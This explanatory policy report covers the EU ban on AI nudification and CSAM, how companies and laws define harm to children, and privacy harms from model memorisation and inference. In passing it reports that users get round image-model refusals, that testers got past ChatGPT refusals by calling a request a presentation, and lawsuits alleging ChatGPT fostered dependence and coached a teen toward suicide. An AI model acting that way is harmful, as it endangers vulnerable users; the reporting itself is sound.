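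The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds the ban on non-consensual images as a new point in Article 5. The ban covers AI systems that generate or manipulate "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person engaged in sexually explicit activities, without their consent. The recitals, which are explanatory paragraphs before the articles, clarify most of these terms. The table applies these terms to adults.

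| Element | Falls inside | Falls outside |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | A lifelike nude of a colleague standing on the moon | A nude cartoon of the same colleague |
| Identifiable person | A neighbour's face, from a holiday photograph, on a nude body | A nude of an invented person |
| Intimate parts | A photograph edited to uncover a woman's breasts | A photograph edited to put her in a bikini |
| Sexually explicit activities | A fake video of a politician having sex, mostly hidden by a sheet | A fake picture of the politician kissing someone |
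| Consent | A nude of an actor who agreed only to a different scene | A nude scene that the actor understood and approved in writing |
| Manipulation | Removing the underwear from a photograph of a half-dressed person | Brightening a photograph in which the person is already nude |

Realism depends on how the person looks or sounds, not on the setting. The invented body doesn't have to resemble the real one, which is sensible because the software has no information about how someone looks undressed. The ban includes audio, so a sexual recording in a cloned voice can also count. It would cover a photorealistic satirical image of a naked president, however obvious the joke, but not one that is plainly a painting.

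Lawmakers listed the intimate parts: the genitals, pubic area and anus, exposed buttocks, and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae. They expressly left out partly nude pictures that reveal none of these. Many of the Grok pictures showed women in bikinis or underwear. A tool that made only pictures like these would not break the new ban, although most Democrats and Republicans in YouGov's poll wanted them forbidden. People could disagree about whether a wet or see-through bikini reveals a listed part.

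The recitals contain no similar list for "sexually explicit activities", which presumably don't include kissing. Tech Policy Press' *How the AI Deepfake Boom is Outpacing Europe's Safeguards* describes a British sex worker who felt sick when she found a fake picture of herself kissing a celebrity. She was used to publishing sexual photographs of herself, but someone else had decided what this picture would show. If the harm is losing control of one's image, the fake kiss belongs in the same category as a fake nude. Lawmakers drew the line at nudity and sex, which are easier to recognise in a picture.

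For an existing sexual photograph, changing the background, adding a heading or improving the contrast doesn't count as manipulation, because none of these exposes more of the body or changes the sexual activity. So this ban wouldn't cover an abuser who uses AI to add a former partner's name to a leaked nude, though other laws may well apply.

Face swaps, the oldest kind of deepfake, are difficult to classify as manipulation or generation. Suppose someone replaces the face in a pornographic video with a neighbour's. The edit exposes no more skin and leaves the sexual act unchanged, so a defence lawyer could argue that it isn't manipulation. The better argument is probably that the software has generated a new sexual video of the neighbour, because she was never in the original.

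### Five conditions for consent

Consent has to be "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit", and the person has to give it for that particular generation or manipulation. EU data protection law uses the same five terms. Each rules out a different excuse:

- *Freely given*: an actor has not consented if she agreed because her employer threatened to fire her.
- *Specific*: agreeing to a nude scene in one film does not cover an advertisement for another.
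- *Informed*: a man who thinks he is trying on clothes virtually has not agreed to a nude picture.
- *Unambiguous*: silence is not consent, and neither is a laughing emoji.
- *Explicit*: a woman who posts nude photographs of herself has not stated that others may make new ones.

Doctors have a narrow exception for patients who can't consent, for instance in an emergency.

The depicted person has to consent, but the person using the software is often someone else. A tick box that says "I have permission" records only the user's claim. The recitals therefore call for a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the depicted person's own consent when a product is intended for intimate images. A site might ask that person to confirm through an identity check and a live photograph. That would help an adult who wants to edit a self-portrait, but the site would have to collect sensitive data that thieves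 could steal.

### A broader definition for children

For CSAM, lawmakers reused the definition in Directive 2011/93/EU. It covers visual material showing a child, meaning anyone under 18, in real or simulated sexually explicit conduct, and depictions of a child's sexual organs for primarily sexual purposes. It also covers people who only appear to be children and "realistic images" of a child who may not exist. The new ban also refers to the directive's definition of a live pornographic performance.

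The definition for children differs from the one for adults in three ways. The child doesn't have to be identifiable, so an invented child can count, but an invented adult can't. Nobody can consent on the child's behalf. The exception for edits that expose nothing more than the original doesn't apply. An anatomical drawing for a paediatric textbook still falls outside the definition because its purpose isn't primarily sexual.

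A picture of a real girl edited to put her in a bikini also seems to fall outside the ban, unless it shows sexually explicit conduct. National laws or a company's own rules may still forbid such pictures. YouGov's American respondents objected to them even more than to similar pictures of adults.

The ban allows activities that national law permits, such as police investigations. The recitals also mention red teaming and evaluations that check whether a system complies. Testers in many countries can't lawfully find out whether a model makes CSAM, and this exception could help them, but only where national law gives them a defence.

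### Different tests for sellers and users

The AI Act separates the *provider*, who puts an AI system on the market or into service, from the *deployer*, who uses it. A provider breaks the new ban if the system is intended to make the prohibited material. A provider also breaks it if the material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that doesn't require significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent it and to correct observed or reported misuse.

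A deployer breaks the ban only if it intentionally uses a system to make such material. Suppose an advertising agency uses a generator without filters to make swimwear posters, and it produces a nude of the model. The agency hasn't broken the ban because it didn't intend the result, although the generator's provider may be in breach. If an employee bypasses the filters of a well-protected generator to make a nude of the model, the agency may be liable and the provider probably isn't.

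The Act's definition of a deployer also excludes people who use AI for purely personal reasons. If a man at home uses AI to undress his neighbour in a photograph, the case belongs in the criminal or civil courts, not with the AI regulator. The ban therefore applies chiefly to businesses, even though private individuals make many of the pictures.

According to the recitals, the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to make such images. The EU instead regulates the products a company sells and the safeguards on them.

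### An app, a general model and published weights

A purpose-built undressing app is the easiest case. Under the AI Act, advertising counts as evidence of a product's intended purpose, so a provider who promises to "undress anyone" has little defence. A more careful provider could claim that the app is only for consenting adults. The regulator would then ask how the app establishes consent. If a tick-box is the only check, the regulator could still find the provider in breach because misuse is foreseeable and the safeguard is weak.

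A general image model has many lawful purposes, so the second situation is the one that matters for its provider. After the Grok affair, it would be hard to argue that nobody could foresee people using an image editor to undress strangers. The outcome then depends on the safeguards. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Koever, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google block requests to show a person naked or in a sexual act, but that users can get round these blocks. One successful trick doesn't prove that the safeguards are inadequate, but the case against the company is much stronger if the same trick works repeatedly and the company doesn't fix it after a report.

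Open-weight models are the hardest to fit into the rule, because the original developer can't control the copies on other people's computers. Under the recitals, the corrections a developer must make therefore depend on how it released the system. Koever explains that someone who removes a model's safeguards becomes responsible for the modified system as if it were a new one. That largely addresses a concern raised by AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decisions. The group had warned that making open-source developers liable for every conceivable misuse would paralyse research and favour the largest companies.

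But the rule still depends on what counts as a "significant technical modification". If a user has to retrain the model for a week, the original developer can reasonably say that the user built something new. That argument is less convincing if the user only has to download a small add-on and click twice. A developer that publishes only the weights could also argue that it has not put an AI system on the market. The ban applies to systems, and the AI Act treats a model as a component that becomes a system once someone adds, for example, an interface.

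If a regulator closes one app, somebody else can build another on the same model weights. The Next Web described an audit in which the research group AI Forensics examined Spaces, the small web applications that people host on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's rules forbid non-consensual sexual imagery, but only 3% of the Spaces in the audit moderated their own output.

### How good do safeguards have to be?

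A major criticism of the ban is that Article 5 does not define "reasonable and adequate", although most cases involving general models depend on those words. The recitals give some guidance. They list possible measures, including cleaning the training data, training a model to refuse, filtering requests and generated images, restricting use, detecting abuse and letting people report it. Under the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the material being generated, even when users try to get around them in foreseeable ways.

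From this explanation, a company can learn what to work on but not when it has done enough. Suppose a platform processes 10 million image edits a day, and 1% of them are attempts to undress a real person. If its filters stop 99.9% of those 100,000 attempts, it still produces 100 fake nudes a day. An engineer could say that the platform has "sufficiently" reduced the likelihood of such images. A victim could reply that Article 5 requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" them, and that a recital can't weaken an article. Because the standard is tied to the state of the art, a company can't keep relying on old filters once better ones exist, but it also can't know today what will be adequate next year.

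The Commission has responded mainly with more guidance. On the day the ban began to apply, it published draft guidelines and invited comments until 8 January 2027, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Companies therefore have to comply before the guidelines are final. This is defensible for purpose-built apps, whose providers can see the problem without guidance, but much harder on a small company that offers an ordinary photo editor.

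### The first days

Mantzarlis (2026), working with a researcher from the think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, found in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the ten most-visited undressing sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the first morning of the ban. The ten sites had attracted 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reported that the only site that appeared to be offline was governed by Estonian law, and that Green MEPs had commissioned the research. The Greens had campaigned for the ban and were pressing for faster enforcement, but anyone could check whether the sites were online.

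The researchers also uploaded a photorealistic, AI-generated picture of a woman to ten sites. None rejected it because of its content, eight began undressing the woman without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. Using an invented woman instead of a real person's photograph was the ethical choice, but it weakens the test as legal evidence, because a nude of an invented adult isn't prohibited. The results make it very likely that the sites would undress a real person too, but don't quite prove it. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators will need either full access to how the sites process uploads or a legally protected way to test them with pictures that real people have donated.

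After one day, it is too early to judge the law, but some authorities were not ready to enforce it. Austria had not yet named a responsible authority, according to the country's Green party (Grüne, 2026). Germany had given the job to its Federal Network Agency, which received more than 40 new posts for its work on AI. National authorities will handle most undressing sites, while the Commission and its AI Office supervise AI built into the largest platforms, such as Grok on X.

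The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Jarovsky (2026) points out in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that for small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is *lower*. An undressing site with a turnover of €2 million could therefore be fined at most €140,000, which may be less than it earns in a month. For such a business, losing access to customers is a greater threat than the fine. The Commission has used its powers under the Digital Services Act to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they are doing to keep undressing apps off their services.

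Some sites that lead people to these tools contain no AI. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of 200 websites for the names of all 720 MEPs. The search connected 50 MEPs, 46 of them women, with deepfake pornography. Only eight appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online. Another 22 appeared on "gateway" sites, which put a link to an undressing app beside a politician's portrait or biography. Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover these sites too, but the present wording doesn't seem to, because a page that only links to a tool doesn't generate or manipulate anything.

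## What counts as harmful content for children?

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) harms the child it depicts regardless of who views it, so a company can ban it for all users without knowing their ages. Anthropic, for example, trains its models to refuse requests that sexualise minors, and it reports apparent CSAM to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which collects such reports in the United States.

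Most other material that people call harmful to children affects the child who reads it. Its effect depends on the child's age, emotional state and reason for asking, which the company usually knows little about.

### Where agreement thins

Sexual role play with a minor comes closest to child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and both Harris and Trump voters overwhelmingly oppose it. Romantic content without sex is less clearly harmful. Many parents would object to a chatbot that plays a 15-year-old girl's boyfriend, but fewer would mind if it helped her write a love story for school.

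Encouraging a child to self-harm is clearly harmful, but some requests for help are harder to classify. A girl who has already cut herself may ask how to keep the wound clean. Refusing could leave her with an infection, while giving only wound-care instructions could make the next cut feel safer. A school nurse would probably treat the wound and ask what was going on, and a good rule would have to describe roughly that response. Eating disorders raise a similar problem, because a 16-year-old wrestler who wants to lose three kilos before a weigh-in may use almost the same words as a classmate with anorexia.

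There is no typical sentence that a company could forbid to prevent emotional dependence. A lonely child may get real comfort from a chatbot, and people disagree about how much is too much. There is no agreement at all about whether frank sexual health information is harmful. If a 14-year-old asks how contraception works, some parents will think it harmful to answer, while others will think it harmful to refuse.

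### How Meta wrote its own definition

In August 2025 Reuters reported on Meta's *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, a document of more than 200 pages that told staff and contractors which chatbot behaviour to treat as acceptable when building and training the company's AI products. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the document, according to the Reuters article, which Global News republished as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*.

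Meta's standards allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to tell children that they were attractive. In one approved example, the chatbot praised the body of a shirtless eight-year-old. The standards prohibited describing a child under 13 in terms suggesting that the child was sexually desirable. Meta presented the standards as a minimum that did not necessarily reflect "ideal or even preferable" answers.

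Meta's rule was closer to an operational definition than most company rules, because a contractor could compare a chatbot's answer with permitted and forbidden examples. But Meta drew the line in the wrong place by treating explicit sexual desire as harmful and romance as harmless, although adults who groom children often begin with flattery and affection.

After Reuters asked about the document, Meta removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic role play with children. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta left other passages that Reuters had flagged unchanged and declined to release the new version. The Decoder (2025) reported that Meta changed its chatbots later that month to block romantic conversations and talk of self-harm with teenagers.

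Stone's explanation is hard to reconcile with the list of people who approved the document. They may have approved the 200 pages without reading every example, but that would make their approval a poor check on its content.

Senators from both parties objected to Meta's standards. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (2025), Republican Josh Hawley demanded every draft of the standards and a list of known gaps and exceptions. Democrat Ed Markey's office pointed out in a letter that Meta claims to bar children from its platforms, yet the standards repeatedly used children in hypothetical conversations with its chatbots. Whoever wrote the example about an eight-year-old presumably expected some children that age to use the chatbots despite the ban.

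### What companies now allow

The five companies differ first over whether minors may talk to their chatbots at all.

| Company | Who may chat | Main limits for minors |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | People aged 13 and over | No romantic language, no encouraging emotional dependence, no implying that the chatbot has feelings |
| Google | Teenagers, and younger children with a parent's permission | Stricter content filters than for adults |
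| Meta | People aged 13 and over | No romantic conversations or talk of self-harm |
| Character.AI | Adults only, for open-ended chat | Teenagers may make stories, videos and streams with characters |
| Anthropic | Adults only, on Claude | Other companies may build products for minors on its models, with added safeguards |

OpenAI has published the most detail. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced principles for users aged 13 to 17, including putting safety ahead of other goals and treating teenagers "like teens", neither talking down to them nor treating them as adults. The model must take extra care with subjects including suicide, sexual role play, disordered eating and requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a separate version of the product that these users have had since August 2026. This version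 includes break reminders, and parents with linked accounts receive alerts in a few high-risk situations.

According to ContentGrip's *OpenAI just added rules for how ChatGPT talks to teens*, the ban on first-person romantic role play with teens applies even when the request is fictional, historical or educational. A 16-year-old rehearsing *Romeo and Juliet* could presumably get ChatGPT to explain the balcony scene, but might not get it to read the other part. A ban this broad can block harmless uses, but it also prevents users from getting around it by calling a request fiction.

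Character.AI, whose users talk to invented personalities, ended open-ended chat for under-18s on 25 November 2025, after first limiting it to two hours a day (Fortune, 2025). It gave teenagers a replacement called Stories, in which they choose how a plot develops (TechRadar, *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged*). In January 2026, Meta announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its own AI characters while it built a new version. Google, by contrast, expanded access in 2025 by opening its Gemini chatbot to children under 13 through accounts that parents manage.

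Anthropic avoids most of the problem on Claude by excluding minors, but other companies use its models in products for children, such as homework tutors. Anthropic tells these companies to add safety features suited to their users, reasoning that the companies know those users best. A small tutoring company therefore has to decide what is suitable for a nine-year-old, although it probably has far fewer specialists than Anthropic.

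OpenAI acknowledges how hard that is. In *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), it wrote that even experienced teams often struggle to turn safety goals into "precise, operational rules", which can lead to gaps, inconsistent enforcement or filters that block too much. It published ready-made rules covering six subjects:

- graphic violence
- graphic sexual content
- harmful body ideals and behaviours
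- dangerous activities and challenges
- romantic or violent role play
- age-restricted goods and services

A developer gives these rules to a model that classifies messages as permitted or forbidden. OpenAI calls them a starting point rather than a complete definition.

### What the law defines

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 puts the worst material for children into a category called "primary priority content". It includes pornography and content that "encourages, promotes or provides instructions for" suicide, self-injury or eating disorders. First aid advice for a cut wouldn't normally count, because it isn't instruction in self-injury. A wrestler's question about a crash diet is harder to classify, because the act also covers behaviours associated with an eating disorder, and crash dieting could be one.

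A second category includes bullying, violent content and dangerous stunts. The act also covers any other content that presents "a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children", but it doesn't specify how many children make up an "appreciable number".

The act fits chatbots imperfectly because its drafters had websites in mind. Its pornography category excludes text-only content, so a written sexual role play would have to fall under the catch-all category instead. The regulator, Ofcom, explained in 2025 that the act doesn't cover some chatbots, such as one that interacts only with its user, doesn't search the web and can't produce pornography. Ministers have since promised to extend the law to more chatbots.

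California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to chatbots capable of "meeting a user's social needs" and sustaining a relationship over several conversations. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that they are not talking to a person and should take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or "directly stating that the minor should engage in sexually explicit conduct". People injured by a violation can sue.

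The word "directly" makes the California rule easy to test, but the rule would still allow much of what Meta's standards permitted. A chatbot could court a 13-year-old for weeks without telling her to do anything sexual. A Washington State law, passed in 2026 and effective in January 2027, comes closer to addressing that harm. It targets "manipulative engagement techniques", such as building a romantic bond with a minor or feigning loneliness when the minor tries to leave. A regulator will have to decide when a chatbot's friendly goodbye counts as feigned loneliness.

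### One answer for a ten-year-old and a seventeen-year-old

A company that writes one answer for all minors will fail some of them. Suppose a user asks what happens at a party where people take ketamine. A 17-year-old going to one tonight needs to know that mixing ketamine with alcohol can stop someone breathing. A ten-year-old who heard the word at school needs a much shorter answer, because the details might frighten him or make him curious.

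British lawmakers allowed for this in part. Websites have to keep primary priority content from children of any age, but for the second category they only have to protect children in the age groups at risk. Most company rules make fewer distinctions by age. OpenAI's teenage version sets the same limits for everyone from 13 to 17, although the model may adjust its tone. Meta's old standards did distinguish between ages, but they put the boundary at 13 and used it to decide how a chatbot could describe a child's body.

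Finer age bands would help only if the company could tell which one a user belongs in.

### Errors in both directions

Anyone can type a false date of birth, and Hwb, the Welsh government's education website, warned that children could easily do so on Character.AI before the company restricted chat. Companies now also estimate age from behaviour. OpenAI's system guesses a user's age from signals such as how old the account is and when the person is usually active. If the company isn't confident, it gives the user the under-18 version. Adults who are misjudged can prove their age through Persona, an identity service, according to CADE's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for teenage users*. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* reported that OpenAI concedes its automated systems make mistakes.

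The effect of misjudging a user's age depends on the company's age rule. An adult whom OpenAI mistakes for a teenager loses some features. Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* explains that the same adult loses access to their Claude account until they pass a check by the verification company Yoti. A 14-year-old whom Anthropic fails to detect gets a product designed for adults, without protections for teenagers.

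The clearest public figures on how much error is tolerable come from a settlement about social media, not chatbots. In August 2026 Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from American states and territories, who had accused it of designing Facebook and Instagram to encourage compulsive use by children. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reported that Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion, about $5 billion of which depends on whether its competitors accept similar rules, and admitted no wrongdoing. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists time limits, night-time blocks and age checks for the two platforms, but no rules for chatbots.

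The settlement does limit how often Meta may mistake minors for adults. EFF (2026), a digital rights group that opposes the deal, published the terms. Within two years, Meta's own age-estimation methods must misjudge no more than 10% of users aged 16 and 17, and 5% of those aged 13 to 15, excluding users who cheat the system. Minors mistaken for adults within these limits could still get adult accounts.

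The settlement doesn't limit how many adults Meta can wrongly flag as teenagers. It only requires Meta to offer them an appeal. If a service had a million teenagers and ten million adults, and its software wrongly flagged 5% of the adults, half a million adults would get teenage accounts, one for every two actual teenagers. A company can miss fewer teenagers by wrongly flagging more adults, and Meta has a reason to do so because the settlement limits only missed teenagers. That may be the right choice if the flagged adults just get a break reminder, but it is harder to defend if they have to upload a passport to read about abortion.

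### Harm that builds up over months

Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, talked to ChatGPT about philosophy before he died by suicide. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, his father says the words "eudaimonia", an ancient Greek term for a life well lived, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. He believes the conversations convinced his son that someone with his character was bound to suffer. No court has tested that claim. If he is right, a reviewer reading one message at a time might have found little to stop, and no sensible filter would block the word "flourishing".

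OpenAI's six ready-made policies have the same limitation. A filter can detect a dangerous challenge or a sexual image in a single message, but dependence appears only in a pattern across messages. Mathilde Cerioli of everyone.AI, a group that advised OpenAI, called content policies "an important first step" and said her organisation had written a separate one on exclusivity and overreliance. The areas OpenAI names for its published under-18 tests include self-harm, eating disorders and sexual content. They do not include emotional dependence, although OpenAI's rules forbid ChatGPT to encourage it.

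A company's records sometimes support opposite conclusions. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025, allege that ChatGPT isolated him from his family and coached him towards suicide. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's reply that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had reported having suicidal thoughts years before he used it. Each of those 100 messages would count as a success if checked alone, but together they could also show that ChatGPT continued the conversation despite more than 100 signs of danger. The family's complaint adds that OpenAI's own monitoring flagged 377 of Raine's messages for self-harm. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

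A company could try to define the pattern by looking for a child who chats for hours every night, a chatbot that discourages him from confiding in his parents, or conversations that grow darker from week to week. Each measure would flag some harmless cases, such as a housebound teenager who practises a foreign language for three hours a day. The company would also have to store and analyse months of a child's private messages. Without such a record, these harms are hard to detect, as are the scattered deaths that a "single incident" test leaves out.

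### The lawsuits so far

Megan Garcia brought the first prominent case in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. In May 2025 the judge let most of her claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). This was an early-stage ruling, so another court could still decide differently. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, a co-defendant, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so the court never ruled on whether the chatbot caused Setzer's death.

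The Raines sued OpenAI in August 2025, and others followed. Fortune (2025) reported that Matthew Bergman, a lawyer behind several cases from that November, accused OpenAI of designing its GPT-4o model to "emotionally entangle users". A California court brought many of these suits together in San Francisco as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) because they raise common questions of law and fact. Some concern adults. There were about two dozen in July 2026, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50 (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). By December there were 33 (The San Francisco Focal, 2026, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*). None appears to have reached a verdict.

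On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states, including Arizona, Kansas and Nebraska, sued OpenAI. Their main charge is that the company told parents its products were safe when they were not (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states cite the ages of 12 and 13 that OpenAI gave for its app, and accuse it of using flattery and imitated emotion to make users dependent and of collecting children's data without proper consent. These cases may be easier to win than the families', because a state that sues over false safety claims doesn't have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death, but a win would do less to establish which conversations are harmful.

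### Tests with children's accounts

Several groups have posed as children to test chatbots. For *Fake Friend* (2025), the Center for Countering Digital Hate registered ChatGPT accounts as 13-year-olds and asked about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. When ChatGPT refused, the researchers could often get an answer by claiming the information was for a presentation. They then sent 60 prompts 20 times each through the API, the interface for software developers, and judged 53% of the 1,200 answers harmful.

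The conversations on the children's accounts are worrying. The 53% figure, however, measures how the model answered risky questions from users in general, not how ChatGPT treats children, because it came from tests through the API, which doesn't transmit the age on an account.

ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, two advocacy groups, tested Character.AI in 2025. Adult researchers spent 50 hours talking to 50 chatbots through accounts registered to children. They counted 669 harmful interactions, or about one every five minutes, and classed 296 of them as grooming or sexual exploitation. Using child accounts made the test more relevant, but the researchers were looking for harmful interactions and judged the results themselves. An ordinary 13-year-old might encounter such messages less often, though the study can't show how much less.

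Common Sense Media, which rates products for families, concluded that nobody under 18 should use AI companions. All this work predates Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat and OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for teenagers, so it is better evidence of why the companies changed their rules than of how well the new rules work. Repeating the tests with the same prompts on current accounts would cost little, and would be more useful if the testers also posed as adults for comparison.

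### Strict bans and children's rights

A ban on companion chatbots for minors has practical advantages. Parents can understand it, testers can check it with one account, and it addresses dependence without having to define it. It also makes the company responsible for preventing harm, rather than relying on a child to notice that something is wrong. In 2025, California's legislature passed a similar bill, which would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to minors unless the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of harms such as encouraging self-harm. No developer can promise that about a language model, so Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, warning that it might amount to a total ban, and signed SB 243 instead.

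The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child gives children the right "to seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds". It also calls for protection from injurious material and for guidance suited to a child's growing abilities. Some participants at the Athens Roundtable had this conflict between access and protection in mind when they warned about broad bans. OpenAI, in a blueprint for European lawmakers, favours requiring age checks and under-18 safety policies while encouraging AI in education. OpenAI has a commercial reason to prefer this approach, since it would lose young customers under a ban, but the approach may still be right.

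EFF's criticism of the Meta settlement shows how a rule against harmful content can block useful information. The settlement's definition of "Age Inappropriate Content" relies on Meta's existing standards for nudity, restricted goods and similar subjects. EFF reports that Meta has used its restricted goods standard to remove information about abortion medication, and has applied its nudity rules inconsistently to posts about breast cancer and testicular self-examination. State attorneys general can now enforce the settlement for ten years, so a company that fears a lawsuit has reason to remove borderline health posts. A company running a chatbot would have the same incentive under a similarly vague rule.

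These arguments are weaker against a ban on romantic role play than against a ban on discussing sex. A 15-year-old who can't have an AI boyfriend can still find out about contraception, but one whose chatbot won't discuss sex may get no reliable answer. Rules about how a chatbot relates to a child therefore seem easier to justify than rules about what a child may know. Some uses fall under both, however. For example, a gay teenager might want to rehearse telling a boy that he likes him, and have nobody at home he could safely practise with.

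## When does a privacy violation become severe?

Most parents would probably let a small safety team read their child's chatbot messages to look for signs of dependence, but would be appalled if an advertiser read them. The messages are the same in both cases, so an employee can't use a red line against "privacy violations" to tell the two cases apart.

### The same fact in different hands

In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (2004) argued that people share information under the norms of a particular setting, such as a clinic or a bank, and that passing it on violates privacy when this breaks those norms. On this view, which she called *contextual integrity*, five things matter: who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and what conditions apply to sharing it.

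Suppose a woman tells her doctor that she has epilepsy. The doctor may tell a neurologist, but telling her employer would be a violation, although the fact and the sender are the same. The conditions under which information is shared can matter as much as who receives it. If she drives a bus and the law requires doctors to notify the licensing authority, the doctor may do so without her consent. Norms also limit what people may ask for. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, notes that a patient's physical condition belongs in a medical conversation but her salary doesn't.

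A developer can turn Nissenbaum's theory into a rule only where people already agree on the norms. They have not yet agreed, for example, on what an AI assistant may tell a hotel about the guest it is booking for. Existing norms can also be bad, as when managers routinely ask young women whether they plan to have children. The theory starts from existing norms but lets people challenge them, and when they do, a company has to decide whether to follow the disputed norm.

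### Four harms under one name

Language models can contribute to at least four harms that people call privacy violations, and each can be minor or severe. This count excludes fake nudes, which have their own rules.

| Harm | A mild case | A severe case |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking personal data from training | A model repeats a plumber's advertised phone number | A model repeats a named patient's HIV status from a stolen file |
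| Inferring private traits from ordinary text | A shop guesses that a customer likes football | Police infer which citizens are gay in a country that jails them for it |
| Identifying anonymous people | A restaurant owner learns who wrote a bad review | A violent man finds the account of the wife who fled from him |
| Mass surveillance | A city counts the phones passing through a station | A government keeps a searchable record of everyone's movements and contacts |

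In the first three rows, severity depends mostly on what can happen to one person and whether anyone can undo it. A company can delete a leaked file, but it can't make the violent husband forget an address. But mass surveillance can be severe even if most people on record never suffer a specific harm, because someone who knows that the government can look up who attended a protest may stay at home.

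### What models remember

Researchers first worried mainly about leaks from training data. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to reproduce hundreds of passages from its training text, including one person's name, email address and phone number. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates of how much language models memorise, ranging from 0.1% to 10% of training sequences, and notes that a model is more likely to memorise text that appears many times. This offers some protection to private people, whose details usually appear on few web pages, but less to anyone whose address has spread across many sites.

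Researchers have paid much less attention to what models can infer about people. The 2025 position paper *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* found that only 5.8% of the published work it reviewed dealt with inferring people's traits indirectly. A company that follows the literature could therefore clean its training data thoroughly and still miss most of the privacy problem.

### What models infer

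In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues asked GPT-4 to guess traits such as location, age and income from the comments of 520 Reddit users. Its first guess was right about 85% of the time. In one example, a commuter complained about waiting for a "hook turn", an unusual traffic manoeuvre that suggests Melbourne. Any reader who knew the term could guess the city, but few people would have gone through thousands of comments looking for such hints.

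More recent experiments have used private conversations and subtler cues. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) studied the complete ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. The researchers removed messages in which users described their own age, gender, religion or family role, then had an open-weight model, Llama 3.3, infer traits of the users from the remaining messages. They scored the guesses with F1, which combines how often a guess is right with how many cases the model finds, and equals 1 for a perfect result. The model scored 0.86 on country, 0.76 on gender and 0.51 on age bracket. The first 5% of a history contained most of what the model needed to guess country and gender.

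The score for country may overstate the model's ability, because some place names may have stayed in the text. Zaman and Garimella say in their introduction that they removed place names, but they describe this step in their method only as part of a separate audit. Llama 3.3 is an old model, though, and current ones would probably do better.

The model treated technical subjects as a sign that the user was a man and fluent English as a sign that the user was American, so it misidentified half of the women and about half of the Pakistani users. It identified nobody aged 45 or over. A wrong inference can also hurt someone, for example if a lender or a border officer acts on it, and the person may never learn that anyone made a guess.

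*LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether talk about other subjects reveals a person's politics. The researchers gave GPT-4o comments from general-topic forums by about 2,000 Reddit users who were popular in either a Republican or a Democratic forum. When it judged one forum's comments at a time, it scored 0.61, not far above the 0.5 expected from random guessing. When the researchers combined its most confident guesses for each user, the score rose to 0.80. Committed partisans are probably easier to classify than most people, but the improvement came only from combining weak clues.

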